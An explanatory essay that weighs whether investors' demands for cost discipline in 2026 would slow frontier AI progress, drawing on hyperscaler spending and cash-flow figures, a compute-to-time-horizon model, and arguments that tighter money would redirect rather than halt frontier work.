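# Why investor cost discipline may not slow frontier AI capability

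## What investors ask of AI developers, and how it could affect capability

Building the most capable AI systems takes enormous amounts of computing, and in 2026 most of the companies that supply it are spending more on data centres and chips than their businesses bring in. Many of their shareholders object, and share prices fell sharply during the year partly for that reason. Some people who want slower development on safety grounds hope that shareholders' objections will slow frontier AI. "Frontier AI" means the most capable systems in existence, and "frontier capability" means what those systems can do. The investors want cost discipline, meaning spending that is efficient and earns an adequate return. If their demands made money scarce or expensive enough to hold back AI progress, the result would be a financially driven slowdown, rather than one that a developer chooses for safety or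 a legislature imposes.

### Spending, cash and returns

Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before capital spending, which is money put into assets it will use for years. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, takes this definition of free cash flow from the accounts of the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. Their capital spending goes mainly to data centres and chips. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft are the clearest examples of hyperscalers. Market reports usually count Meta and Oracle too, and some now add SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. A company with positive free cash flow can pay dividends or buy back its own shares, but when free cash flow is negative, it has to draw on reserves, borrow or sell new shares.

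Suppose a company has operating cash flow of $100 billion and buys $120 billion of chips. Its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it must find that money elsewhere. Its profit looks much better because accountants spread the cost of the chips over their working life, which at five years means a charge of only $24 billion a year. If investors expect a return of 10 per cent a year, the chips must bring in about $32 billion a year, after electricity and other running costs, to repay their price and earn that return over five years. If the chips are obsolete after three years, they must bring in about $48 billion a year.

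Much therefore depends on how long a chip stays useful. The hyperscalers assume five to six years, while critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue that the useful life is shorter. The financial data company FactSet (2026) found that rental rates and second-hand prices for chips three to six years old were holding up, which supports the companies' assumption, though it attributed this partly to the current shortage of computing power.

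Alphabet's third quarter of 2026 resembles the invented example. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports capital spending of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, which implies operating cash flow of about $42 billion. Operating income rose 30 per cent from a year earlier.

### Who supplies the money

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for nearly all of this spending themselves. FactSet calculates that new debt equalled 9 per cent of the five largest companies' capital spending in fiscal 2024 and 32 per cent in the year to mid-2026. In June 2026 Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share sale. A company that needs outside money has to consider what lenders and shareholders want, and they do not all want the same thing.

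Public shareholders cannot ask the company for their money back, but they can sell their shares, which lowers the share price and reduces what the next share sale raises. They can also vote, unless founders have kept control, and press for dividends and buybacks. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) reports the trader Freddy Lavric's view that companies have two to three years to show that AI is adding revenue, widening margins and improving cash flow. After that, Lavric expects investors to question whether the investment has gone too far.

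A loan contract obliges the borrower to pay interest and repay the loan whatever happens. Lenders gain nothing extra if AI succeeds, so they worry about the bad outcomes. They can charge more or decline to lend again, and a credit-rating agency's opinion affects both decisions. In July 2026 the agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to one step above speculative grade. Oracle had told investors to expect $90 billion to $95 billion of capital spending in its fiscal 2027, while S&P had forecast $60 billion, PPC Land reported. According to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026), S&P now watches whether AI revenue arrives, whether demand lasts, and whether the industry is building too much. It also watches commitments that work like debt but aren't called debt. FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that the five companies do not yet show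 as liabilities on their balance sheets. Lenders have the most power over the neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them.

Credit is still available. US hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026).

Private investors in AI developers hold shares that do not trade on an exchange, so they cannot sell quickly in response to bad news. Their bargaining power comes mostly at the next funding round, when the developer needs more money. They have generally accepted losses in exchange for growth. If a developer later goes public, public shareholders do not necessarily gain control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for a public share sale as leaving its founders largely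 in charge indefinitely, through a special class of share.

Cloud and chip suppliers that also invest in developers differ from other investors. Alphabet holds a stake in Anthropic, and changes in the stake's value show up in Alphabet's earnings (정, 2026, *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*). Anthropic also runs its AI on Google's chips, so if Anthropic grows, Alphabet gains as both an owner and a seller. An investor in that position can ask for long purchase commitments and has a reason to tolerate losses that a pension fund would not. It also stands to lose both sales and the value of its stake if the developer struggles. FactSet lists dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers among the credit weaknesses it sees across the hyperscalers.

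### The sums in 2026 and 2027

Five companies' guidance from the October 2026 earnings season puts their combined capital spending for the year at up to $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon accounts for $220 billion and Microsoft for about $170 billion, while Alphabet may spend as much as $205 billion, Meta $145 billion and SpaceX $88 billion. The total excludes Oracle.

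Forecasts of capital spending in 2027 all exceed $1 trillion, but they cover different companies. Goldman Sachs strategists expect the five largest US hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), and estimate that these companies need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even. The projection in S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) includes SpaceX. The forecast from the research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, includes four Chinese companies.

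| Source | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiroz-Gutierrez (company guidance) | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX | up to $828bn | no figure |
| Murugaboopathy and Dogra (analysts' consensus, July) | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | about $730bn | no figure |
| الاقتصادية (Goldman Sachs) | Five largest US hyperscalers | no figure | $1.2tn |
| S&P Global Ratings | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX | no figure | over $1.3tn |
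| Telecompaper (TrendForce) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957bn | over $1.5tn |

These totals include non-AI spending because companies do not consistently disclose the AI portion. Some totals include leased assets, while others count only cash. Part of the increase comes from higher prices, especially for memory chips, so computing capacity grows less than spending does. Forecasts also change quickly. The consensus for five companies' 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July.

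Capital spending has risen just as abruptly relative to cash flow. In May the investment bank Jefferies projected that US hyperscalers' capital spending would take 92 per cent of their operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41 per cent in 2023, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). That projection already looks low, since Advisor Perspectives (2026) put the five largest companies' combined spending above their operating cash flow by the second quarter. Of the five companies Quiroz-Gutierrez counted, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Oracle is the extreme case, with capital spending at 174 per cent of operating cash flow in the fiscal year that ended in May.

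The gap exists because the five companies' capital spending has grown faster than their operating cash flow. Epoch AI fitted trends to their accounts from 2023 to early 2026 and found capital spending growing about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow about 23 per cent. S&P does not expect free cash flow to recover until 2029, and even that depends on revenue growth speeding up and spending growth slowing in 2028.

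### Where the computation goes

It is tempting to read $828 billion as the price of the next frontier model. It is nothing of the kind.

AI developers use training compute to produce a model, experimental compute to test ideas before and between large training runs, and inference compute to run the finished model, mainly for users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the final run, which produces a named model, as the last step of a long process. Developers first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release.

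Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's year-end projections, that the company spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The final training runs were part of the $4.1 billion. OpenAI is larger and has grown since then, and Epoch AI puts its 2026 compute spending, for all purposes, at about $50 billion, or roughly 6 per cent of the $828 billion. The comparison is loose because OpenAI mostly rents its chips, while the hyperscalers' figure is for buying them.

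At the end of 2025, companies could have cut a great deal of AI spending without affecting frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute between them at that time. About half of Google's compute went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used around half of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative and expects the leading developers' share to rise.

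### Three claims in a chain

Investor pressure can reduce AI risk by slowing development only if it cuts spending, lower spending slows frontier progress, and slower frontier progress lowers risk. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, because any one can be false while the other two are true.

Investor pressure may fail to cut spending because the company finds the money elsewhere, or because its managers fear falling behind more than a lower share price. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, gives roughly this explanation for the companies' refusal to yield, saying they regard computing capacity as the main source of capability and competitive advantage. Companies can also make cuts elsewhere first. FactSet expects shrinking free cash flow to squeeze share buybacks and research outside AI, and to make companies generally cautious about capital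 spending only if AI returns disappoint.

A more basic problem with this first claim is that investors can want higher returns without wanting development to halt. An investor who thinks chips earn too little would be satisfied if they earned more, and selling a better model is one way to raise those earnings. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, called Alphabet's trouble a "how do we pay for it" problem and denied that demand was lacking. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making AI that improves AI the core business plan, so shareholders who buy on those terms are paying for faster progress. The company also warns that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this.

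Even if spending falls, capability growth may not slow, or not soon. Epoch AI regards the growth of computing for training and research as a crucial ingredient of AI progress, which supports the view that lower spending would slow capability. But capital spending adds to a stock of chips, so computing power can keep growing without any increase in spending. A company that owns 100,000 chips and buys another 100,000 every year has 200,000 after one year and 300,000 after two, until the old ones wear out. Its growth slows from 100 per cent to 50, but it does not stop. Frontier developers can also take a larger share of whatever the industry builds. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year through 2025 while the world's tripled. Total construction will limit the leading developers' growth only once they have absorbed most of the supply.

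Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Multiplying it by training compute gives effective compute. A developer that halves its training compute but doubles its algorithmic efficiency has the same effective compute as before, so a budget is a poor proxy for capability. Researchers often measure capability directly by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person.

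The third claim, about safety, can't be settled with financial data. A slower frontier might give researchers and governments more time. But a company short of cash might also spend less on safety work, and the frontier might consolidate as weaker developers merge, sell themselves or close. A lull in demand could also create a compute overhang, which is idle or cheap capacity that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone used it.

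## The view that tighter money would slow frontier AI

Since about 2019, AI capability, the computation used to develop it, and the investment that pays for that computation have all grown exponentially. If computation drives capability and investment drives computation, then investors who slow the growth of spending also slow the growth of capability. One of the writer Benjamin Todd's readers made a similar argument in an exchange about the effects of a crash in AI shares, and added that a crash would probably also reduce the number of people entering the field. The reader thought few technologies were this sensitive to investment. For example, a crash would probably have harmed the iPhone much less, because in 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash that it had no good way to invest.

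On this argument, shareholders could end exponential growth without asking for cuts, just by holding the annual budget flat. Exponential growth requires the same multiple every year, which a flat budget can't sustain. A company that starts with 100,000 chips and buys 100,000 more each year increases its stock by 100 per cent in the first year, 50 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

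*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a short mathematical model to try to estimate how much slower growth in compute would hold back AI capability. It is the most careful version of the view that tighter money would slow frontier AI, and the model is simple enough that readers can see exactly where they might disagree.

### A model of computation and task length

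Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each system, relating its chance of success to how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months.

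The model begins with the assumption that a system's horizon depends only on the effective compute behind it:

horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is a smooth function whose shape Whitfill and colleagues leave open at this stage.

They then need an account of where algorithmic efficiency comes from, and they borrow an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

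rate of increase of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments helps. The exponent β sets how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. The higher A already is, the more experiments it takes to raise it by another 10 per cent.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which varies with E^λ / A^β. Growth in experimental compute raises the numerator, so algorithms improve faster, but better algorithms also raise the denominator, which slows further improvement. The two effects eventually balance, and algorithmic efficiency then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. At recent rates of compute growth, half of this adjustment happens within months, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore the delay.

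In this model, algorithmic progress needs compute, so slower spending would slow capability growth through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. The whole argument depends on this step, though people commonly think algorithmic progress would continue if spending slowed.

What remains is the shape of F. Time horizon and research compute have both grown at steady rates, and within the model that can happen only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If developers also keep splitting their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the result is:

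horizon growth = s × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

Here s is the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The factors multiplying compute growth are constant, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

"Growth" in this equation means doublings per year. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, compute doubles once a year instead of twice. That halves the growth rate, so the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14. By the same arithmetic, the company that buys 100,000 chips every year would have a doubling time of 14 months in the first year, about 24 in the second and about 34 in the third. The doubling time would lengthen less if chips improved from year to year, because the same budget would then buy more computation.

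Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.454 and take an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With compute growing fourfold a year, training compute doubles twice a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.9 times. Effective compute therefore doubles 3.9 times a year, and the horizon doubles about 1.8 times, or once every 6.8 months, which is close to the trend METR measured.

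### How well the evidence supports it

The history that inspired the model can't be used to test it, because compute growth was roughly steady from 2018 to 2025. Nobody has seen what happens to time horizons when that growth halves. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other.

Whitfill and colleagues instead studied two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained the models in its family with the same methods at different sizes, so algorithmic efficiency stays roughly fixed while training compute varies. If F is a power law, a plot of time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families even though their methods differ. For Qwen, they inferred time horizons from scores on standard benchmarks. For Llama, they ran METR's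 tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does, and they advise giving that measurement less weight.

They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. This slope accounted for most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The data covered a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute.

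The line flattened at the top, where extra compute produced smaller gains. This may be partly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size fell as the models got larger. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant among the models METR tracks. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for Llama's falling ratio by calculating the least compute that could have reached the same training error with the best balance of model size and data, which raised the R² to 0.949.

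The curve still flattened somewhat after the correction, which strengthens the case for a slowdown. If returns are diminishing, a developer needs more compute to reach any given horizon, so slower compute growth means a longer wait. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the curve to bend, the fit improved to 0.972, and the delay to week-long tasks in their forecast rose from two years to seven.

The comparison covers only two model families, both from 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computation while it works out an answer. Comparing larger and smaller versions of Llama and Qwen is weak evidence of how much more those techniques achieve with a bigger budget.

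A larger gap is that the test concerns only F. It bears on whether more training compute lengthens the horizon, which few people doubt, but not on whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. With the constants above, algorithms supply almost half of the growth in effective compute. If they kept improving at their old pace while compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, effective compute would double 2.9 times a year instead of 3.9, and the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to a little over nine. That slowdown is much milder than a stretch to 14 months, and the Llama and Qwen results are equally compatible with both.

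### Research labour

In the model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so researchers are never the constraint. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. It also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms so quickly that progress speeds up without additional hardware.

An appendix relaxes this assumption by treating research effort as a blend of experimental compute and labour, but adding human labour changes the result little. Labour carries about two-thirds of the weight, a figure also taken from the earlier work on OpenAI, whose staff was growing 1.6-fold a year. If staff numbers keep growing at that rate while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50, and the doubling time goes from seven months to nearly 13. If investors also tighten the hiring budget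 so that labour growth halves, the fall returns to 50 per cent.

The appendix supports the slowdown view less strongly once AI systems do the research. The labour term is small only because 1.6-fold growth is slow next to fourfold growth in compute. With the same constants, effective research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to fully offset a halving of compute growth. No company can hire that fast, but one that can run many copies of a capable AI researcher might reach that rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate this autumn that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 per cent of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company with faster researchers would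 also buy more compute for them.

If Tadepalli is right, compute remains the key input to watch even at a company where AI does much of the research, because AI systems doing research also need chips that must be bought or rented. A developer short of money has fewer chips, but it keeps the ideas its employees already have. The blended equation does not capture this, because it treats labour and compute as separate quantities that can substitute for each other.

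### The 2025 forecast and the record of 2026

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues had to project future compute. They reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and then used OpenAI's own projections to 2030, reported in the press in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. They assumed that after 2030 growth would stay at its 2029–30 rate, and that a dollar would keep buying more computation each year, as it had before.

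On this path, AI systems reach month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

OpenAI's projection already contained this slowdown, without any shareholder revolt. Tighter money would bring it forward or make it deeper.

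So far spending has exceeded forecasters' expectations. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending at about $13 billion in mid-2025, roughly 2.2 times the level a year earlier, and its estimate for 2026 is about $50 billion. These figures may not cover quite the same things, but they show no sign of a funding shortage. Global figures don't show one either. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists Epoch AI data in which the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. None of this refutes the forecast, because the slowdown it predicts doesn't begin until about 2028.

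The time-horizon trend has proved less accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have taken the leading system to roughly four hours by February 2026. Instead, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the number literally, because METR has few very long tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 hours to 66, but even the lower bound is above the old trend.

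This makes the forecast's 2033 date for month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability now look much too late. If a working month is about 167 hours, a system at 12 hours needs just under four more doublings. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, that means spring 2028, before the projected slowdown in compute has had time to take effect. The proportional rule could still hold from a higher starting point, but it would imply a far shorter delay for this milestone, and most of the effect would fall on longer tasks and higher reliability.

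If horizons began to grow faster while compute growth stayed the same, then the rule's constant ratio between the two does not hold, and something besides the quantity of compute was at work. That could be AI-assisted research, or a one-off gain from new training methods, which would fade. Public measurements can't yet distinguish between these explanations. METR has warned since May that its older set of tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

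Time horizon is also an imperfect measure of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the earlier growth came from this easier range, so a forecaster who extrapolates it will overestimate the gain from each unit of compute. The recent speed is more striking as a result, because the jump from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 happened entirely in the harder range.

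A month-long horizon on the benchmark may also overstate the length of task AI can complete in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on real work inside the two companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Tighter money might therefore delay a benchmark milestone and its practical equivalent by quite different numbers of years.

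### Uncertain returns and longer waits

The model takes the path of compute as given. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would slow the growth of compute even if they believed in AI, because the returns are uncertain and the sums have become enormous. An investor who was sure that a thousand times more compute would pay for itself should buy it at once, but one who only thinks it likely does better to buy ten times more, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next tenfold increase. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre had already required nearly $10 billion of hardware, and mistakenly scaling up a thousandfold from there would be ruinous. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

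Going in steps would matter little if each step were quick. Edelman and Ho's second point is that the steps get slower as they get bigger. A lead time, in their sense, is the wait between planning a project to build a new model and deploying that model. It grows because larger projects run into different obstacles:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
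| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

One analysis's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing hardware is worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times moves the date to about 2035. The delay would first slow the growth of a developer's total stock of chips. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger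 share of that stock, which would leave less for experiments and for serving users.

Cost discipline makes these waits add up, because investors who insist on seeing returns from one data centre before funding the next have to sit through the full wait every time. Funding the next one earlier lets the steps overlap, so a two-year lead time delays only the first delivery. The hyperscalers have been doing this. They raised their spending plans for 2026 and 2027 while the returns on earlier data centres were still in dispute, which helps explain why the slowdown that Edelman and Ho expected "soon" has yet to show up in the spending figures. Their argument describes what would happen if investors got the discipline they wanted, which in 2026 they mostly haven't.

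Edelman and Ho give several reasons to doubt their own argument. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's earning power before it is deployed. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when similar projects typically take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before funding arrives, and a government could spend heavily to speed things up. Edelman and Ho think lead times might grow by only a few months for each tenfold increase, but they are confident that lead times will grow.

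A year later, in contrast to that argument, Epoch AI's own *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this to buy Google's AI chips, to be released in about 16 instalments. These resemble the stepwise investing of the 2025 argument, except that lenders release the money as equipment is delivered, without first requiring Anthropic to show a return.

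Executives of three neoclouds, CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, discussed the same market on a panel that The Information hosted in 2026. The panel's diagnosis was that capital, more than compute, had become the primary bottleneck. Neoclouds depend on borrowing, so they have an interest in saying this. Still, the two accounts don't really conflict, because Broadcom and Google had promised to cover part of the losses on Anthropic's deals, and a smaller borrower without such a backer faces a harder market. For tight money to slow the frontier, the shortage would have to reach developers like Anthropic, and as of August it had not.

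### If the revenue does not come

Bengio and colleagues treat investment as one of several possible bottlenecks on progress to 2030. They put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. Consumers' trust in AI was low on average, and many businesses were struggling to adopt it. If the hundreds of billions going into data centres failed to produce revenue, companies might sharply reduce their investment in scale. Training compute, which had been growing about fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, creating "a potential ceiling on capability progress".

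In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a developer whose compute stopped growing would still run experiments and find better algorithms. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take longer than the one before, but progress would never reach a fixed limit, so by their reasoning "ceiling" is too strong a word. Bengio and colleagues themselves expect gains to depend more on algorithms if spending slows. They don't say how fast algorithms would improve with less compute to test them on, and the severity of the slowdown depends on that rate.

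The same report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Scarcer investment plays a part in two of them. In one, progress stalls completely, and a significant drop in AI investment is one of the possible causes. In the other, progress slows as investors see lower returns, developers find it harder to keep scaling, and hardware, energy and data run short. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, including one in which progress accelerates. Scarcer investment could therefore plausibly slow AI, but the scenarios don't show how likely investors are to cut back.

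### Share prices and investment

A crash in AI shares would not necessarily slow frontier AI. A company that pays for its data centres out of operating cash flow can keep building at any share price, if its managers can tolerate angry shareholders. A lower price matters when the company sells new shares, because it must issue more of them to raise the same sum. If Alphabet's share price had been 20 per cent lower at its $84.75 billion sale in June, it would have had to issue 25 per cent more shares. That would have annoyed existing shareholders, but Alphabet could still have bought the chips.

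Todd made a similar point in reply to the reader who expected a crash to end the exponential trend. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow capabilities a lot, but argued that shares could crash without investment falling much, especially as the hyperscalers' revenues don't swing much with the economy. This had seemed more plausible to Todd when the original article was written, because capital spending was then much lower relative to revenue and less of it depended on debt. Some advocates hope that a crash would also create a political opening for regulation, which would be a different route to a slowdown.

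Todd also pointed out that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut capital spending now, capabilities might not be affected for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new money. The reader had not considered this, and came to think it less likely that falling investment and disappointing capabilities would reinforce each other. Long lead times extend the delay. If a developer cancels a data centre in 2027 that was due to open in 2029, it loses no computing power until 2029 and has two years to find the capacity elsewhere.

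## The view that tighter money would redirect frontier AI work

Investors who complain about AI spending mostly want better returns, and a developer can offer those without giving up its best research. It can close projects that earn nothing, train its models more cheaply or use its chips more profitably. Investors can also move their money from a weak developer to a strong one. On this view, tighter money changes who does frontier work and what it costs, with little effect on how fast AI capability advances.

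Zvi Mowshowitz took roughly this position in late 2025. Mowshowitz saw about a one-in-four chance that the Nasdaq share index would fall by 20 per cent and stay down for six months within the next few years, but expected even a financial crisis to have at most modest effects on when dangerous superintelligence arrived, since most falls in share prices would not mean that the technology was in trouble. Benjamin Todd had similarly said in 2024 that a crash would lengthen timelines modestly, mainly because start-ups without revenue would fail to raise money.

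To quantify "modest", Todd said that if AI shares halved, he might expect transformative AI a couple of years later. That delay is small in a forecast that runs for decades, but it is large for someone who wants more time for safety research before 2030, and longer than most proposed policies would deliver. Some of the disagreement between the two views is therefore about what counts as a slowdown.

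Past market crashes are weak evidence of how tighter money would affect frontier AI work. Nvidia's shares lost about 60 per cent of their value at one point in 2022, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT that year, but its funding needs were then small enough for Microsoft alone to meet.

### What investors would cut first

The policy writer Leicht points out in *Bubble Politics* that many AI investments are bets against each other. Investors have funded both a future in which a few countries host data centres for the whole world and one in which every country builds its own. They have also funded both the developers of general models and "wrapper" companies, which build products on top of those models and would lose their customers if the models became good enough. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, investors in the others will sell.

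Leicht expects the leading developers to suffer less than most, because they depend least on how the future unfolds and because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centres. He concedes that their valuations would fall and that they would lose some staff and access to compute. These losses could slow their work, so he disagrees with people who expect a slowdown mainly about how large it would be.

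The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) gives figures that the Financial Times took from OpenAI's audited accounts. OpenAI spent about $34 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development, against revenue of about $13 billion. Eliminating the nearly $6 billion spent on sales and marketing would have closed less than a third of the $21 billion gap, even if no customers had left. Under mild pressure from investors, a developer might cut only waste. But investors who had insisted that OpenAI break even in 2025 would have had to push for cuts to research, because cuts elsewhere could not have closed the gap.

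Investors have been happy to pay for research at a developer whose products sell. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had weakened demand for its shares, while Anthropic had proved its discipline. But Anthropic did not stay frugal, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year while OpenAI's grows threefold.

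Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold in about five months and had passed $47 billion by May 2026. A company growing that fast can raise money whatever its spending habits, so it would be a stretch to credit thrift for Anthropic's fundraising. The episode still fits the redirection view well, because investors favoured the developer with the better return and that developer bought more chips.

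### Cheaper training

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey goes further and argues, in a December 2025 New York Times opinion article, that a crash would make AI better. Telecomlive's *A bursting bubble would be great for AI* reprints the opening, and Low (2025), in *Why A Bursting Bubble Would Make AI More Effective, Productive*, reprints much of the rest. Frey's argument is based on the theory of "directed technical change", which holds that innovators work hardest to use less of whatever has become scarce. For example, after the Mississippi flooded cotton country in 1927, up to four-fifths of families left some counties, and landlords there adopted tractors faster than those in neighbouring counties. Frey expects AI companies short of chips to respond in the same way, and sees DeepSeek, a Chinese developer working around US export controls, as an early case.

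The flood shows that a shortage can redirect effort, but it is poor evidence that a shortage produces progress. Tractors already existed, and the shortage of labour only gave landlords a reason to buy them. The example also does not establish that the flooded counties grew more cotton than they would have with both tractors and workers. A rich AI developer also has strong reason to look for efficiencies. Cutting a $50 billion compute bill by 10 per cent saves $5 billion, while the same percentage cut saves a company that spends $5 billion only $500 million.

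Frey's other main example works against the argument. In the 1980s, AI companies tried to reproduce human reasoning with thousands of hand-written "if-then" rules. The boom collapsed, laboratories closed, and researchers turned to systems that learn from examples. Those systems became the basis of modern AI, but neural networks came to dominate the field only after 2012. If investors caused another pause that long, the people who hope financial pressure will slow AI would be right.

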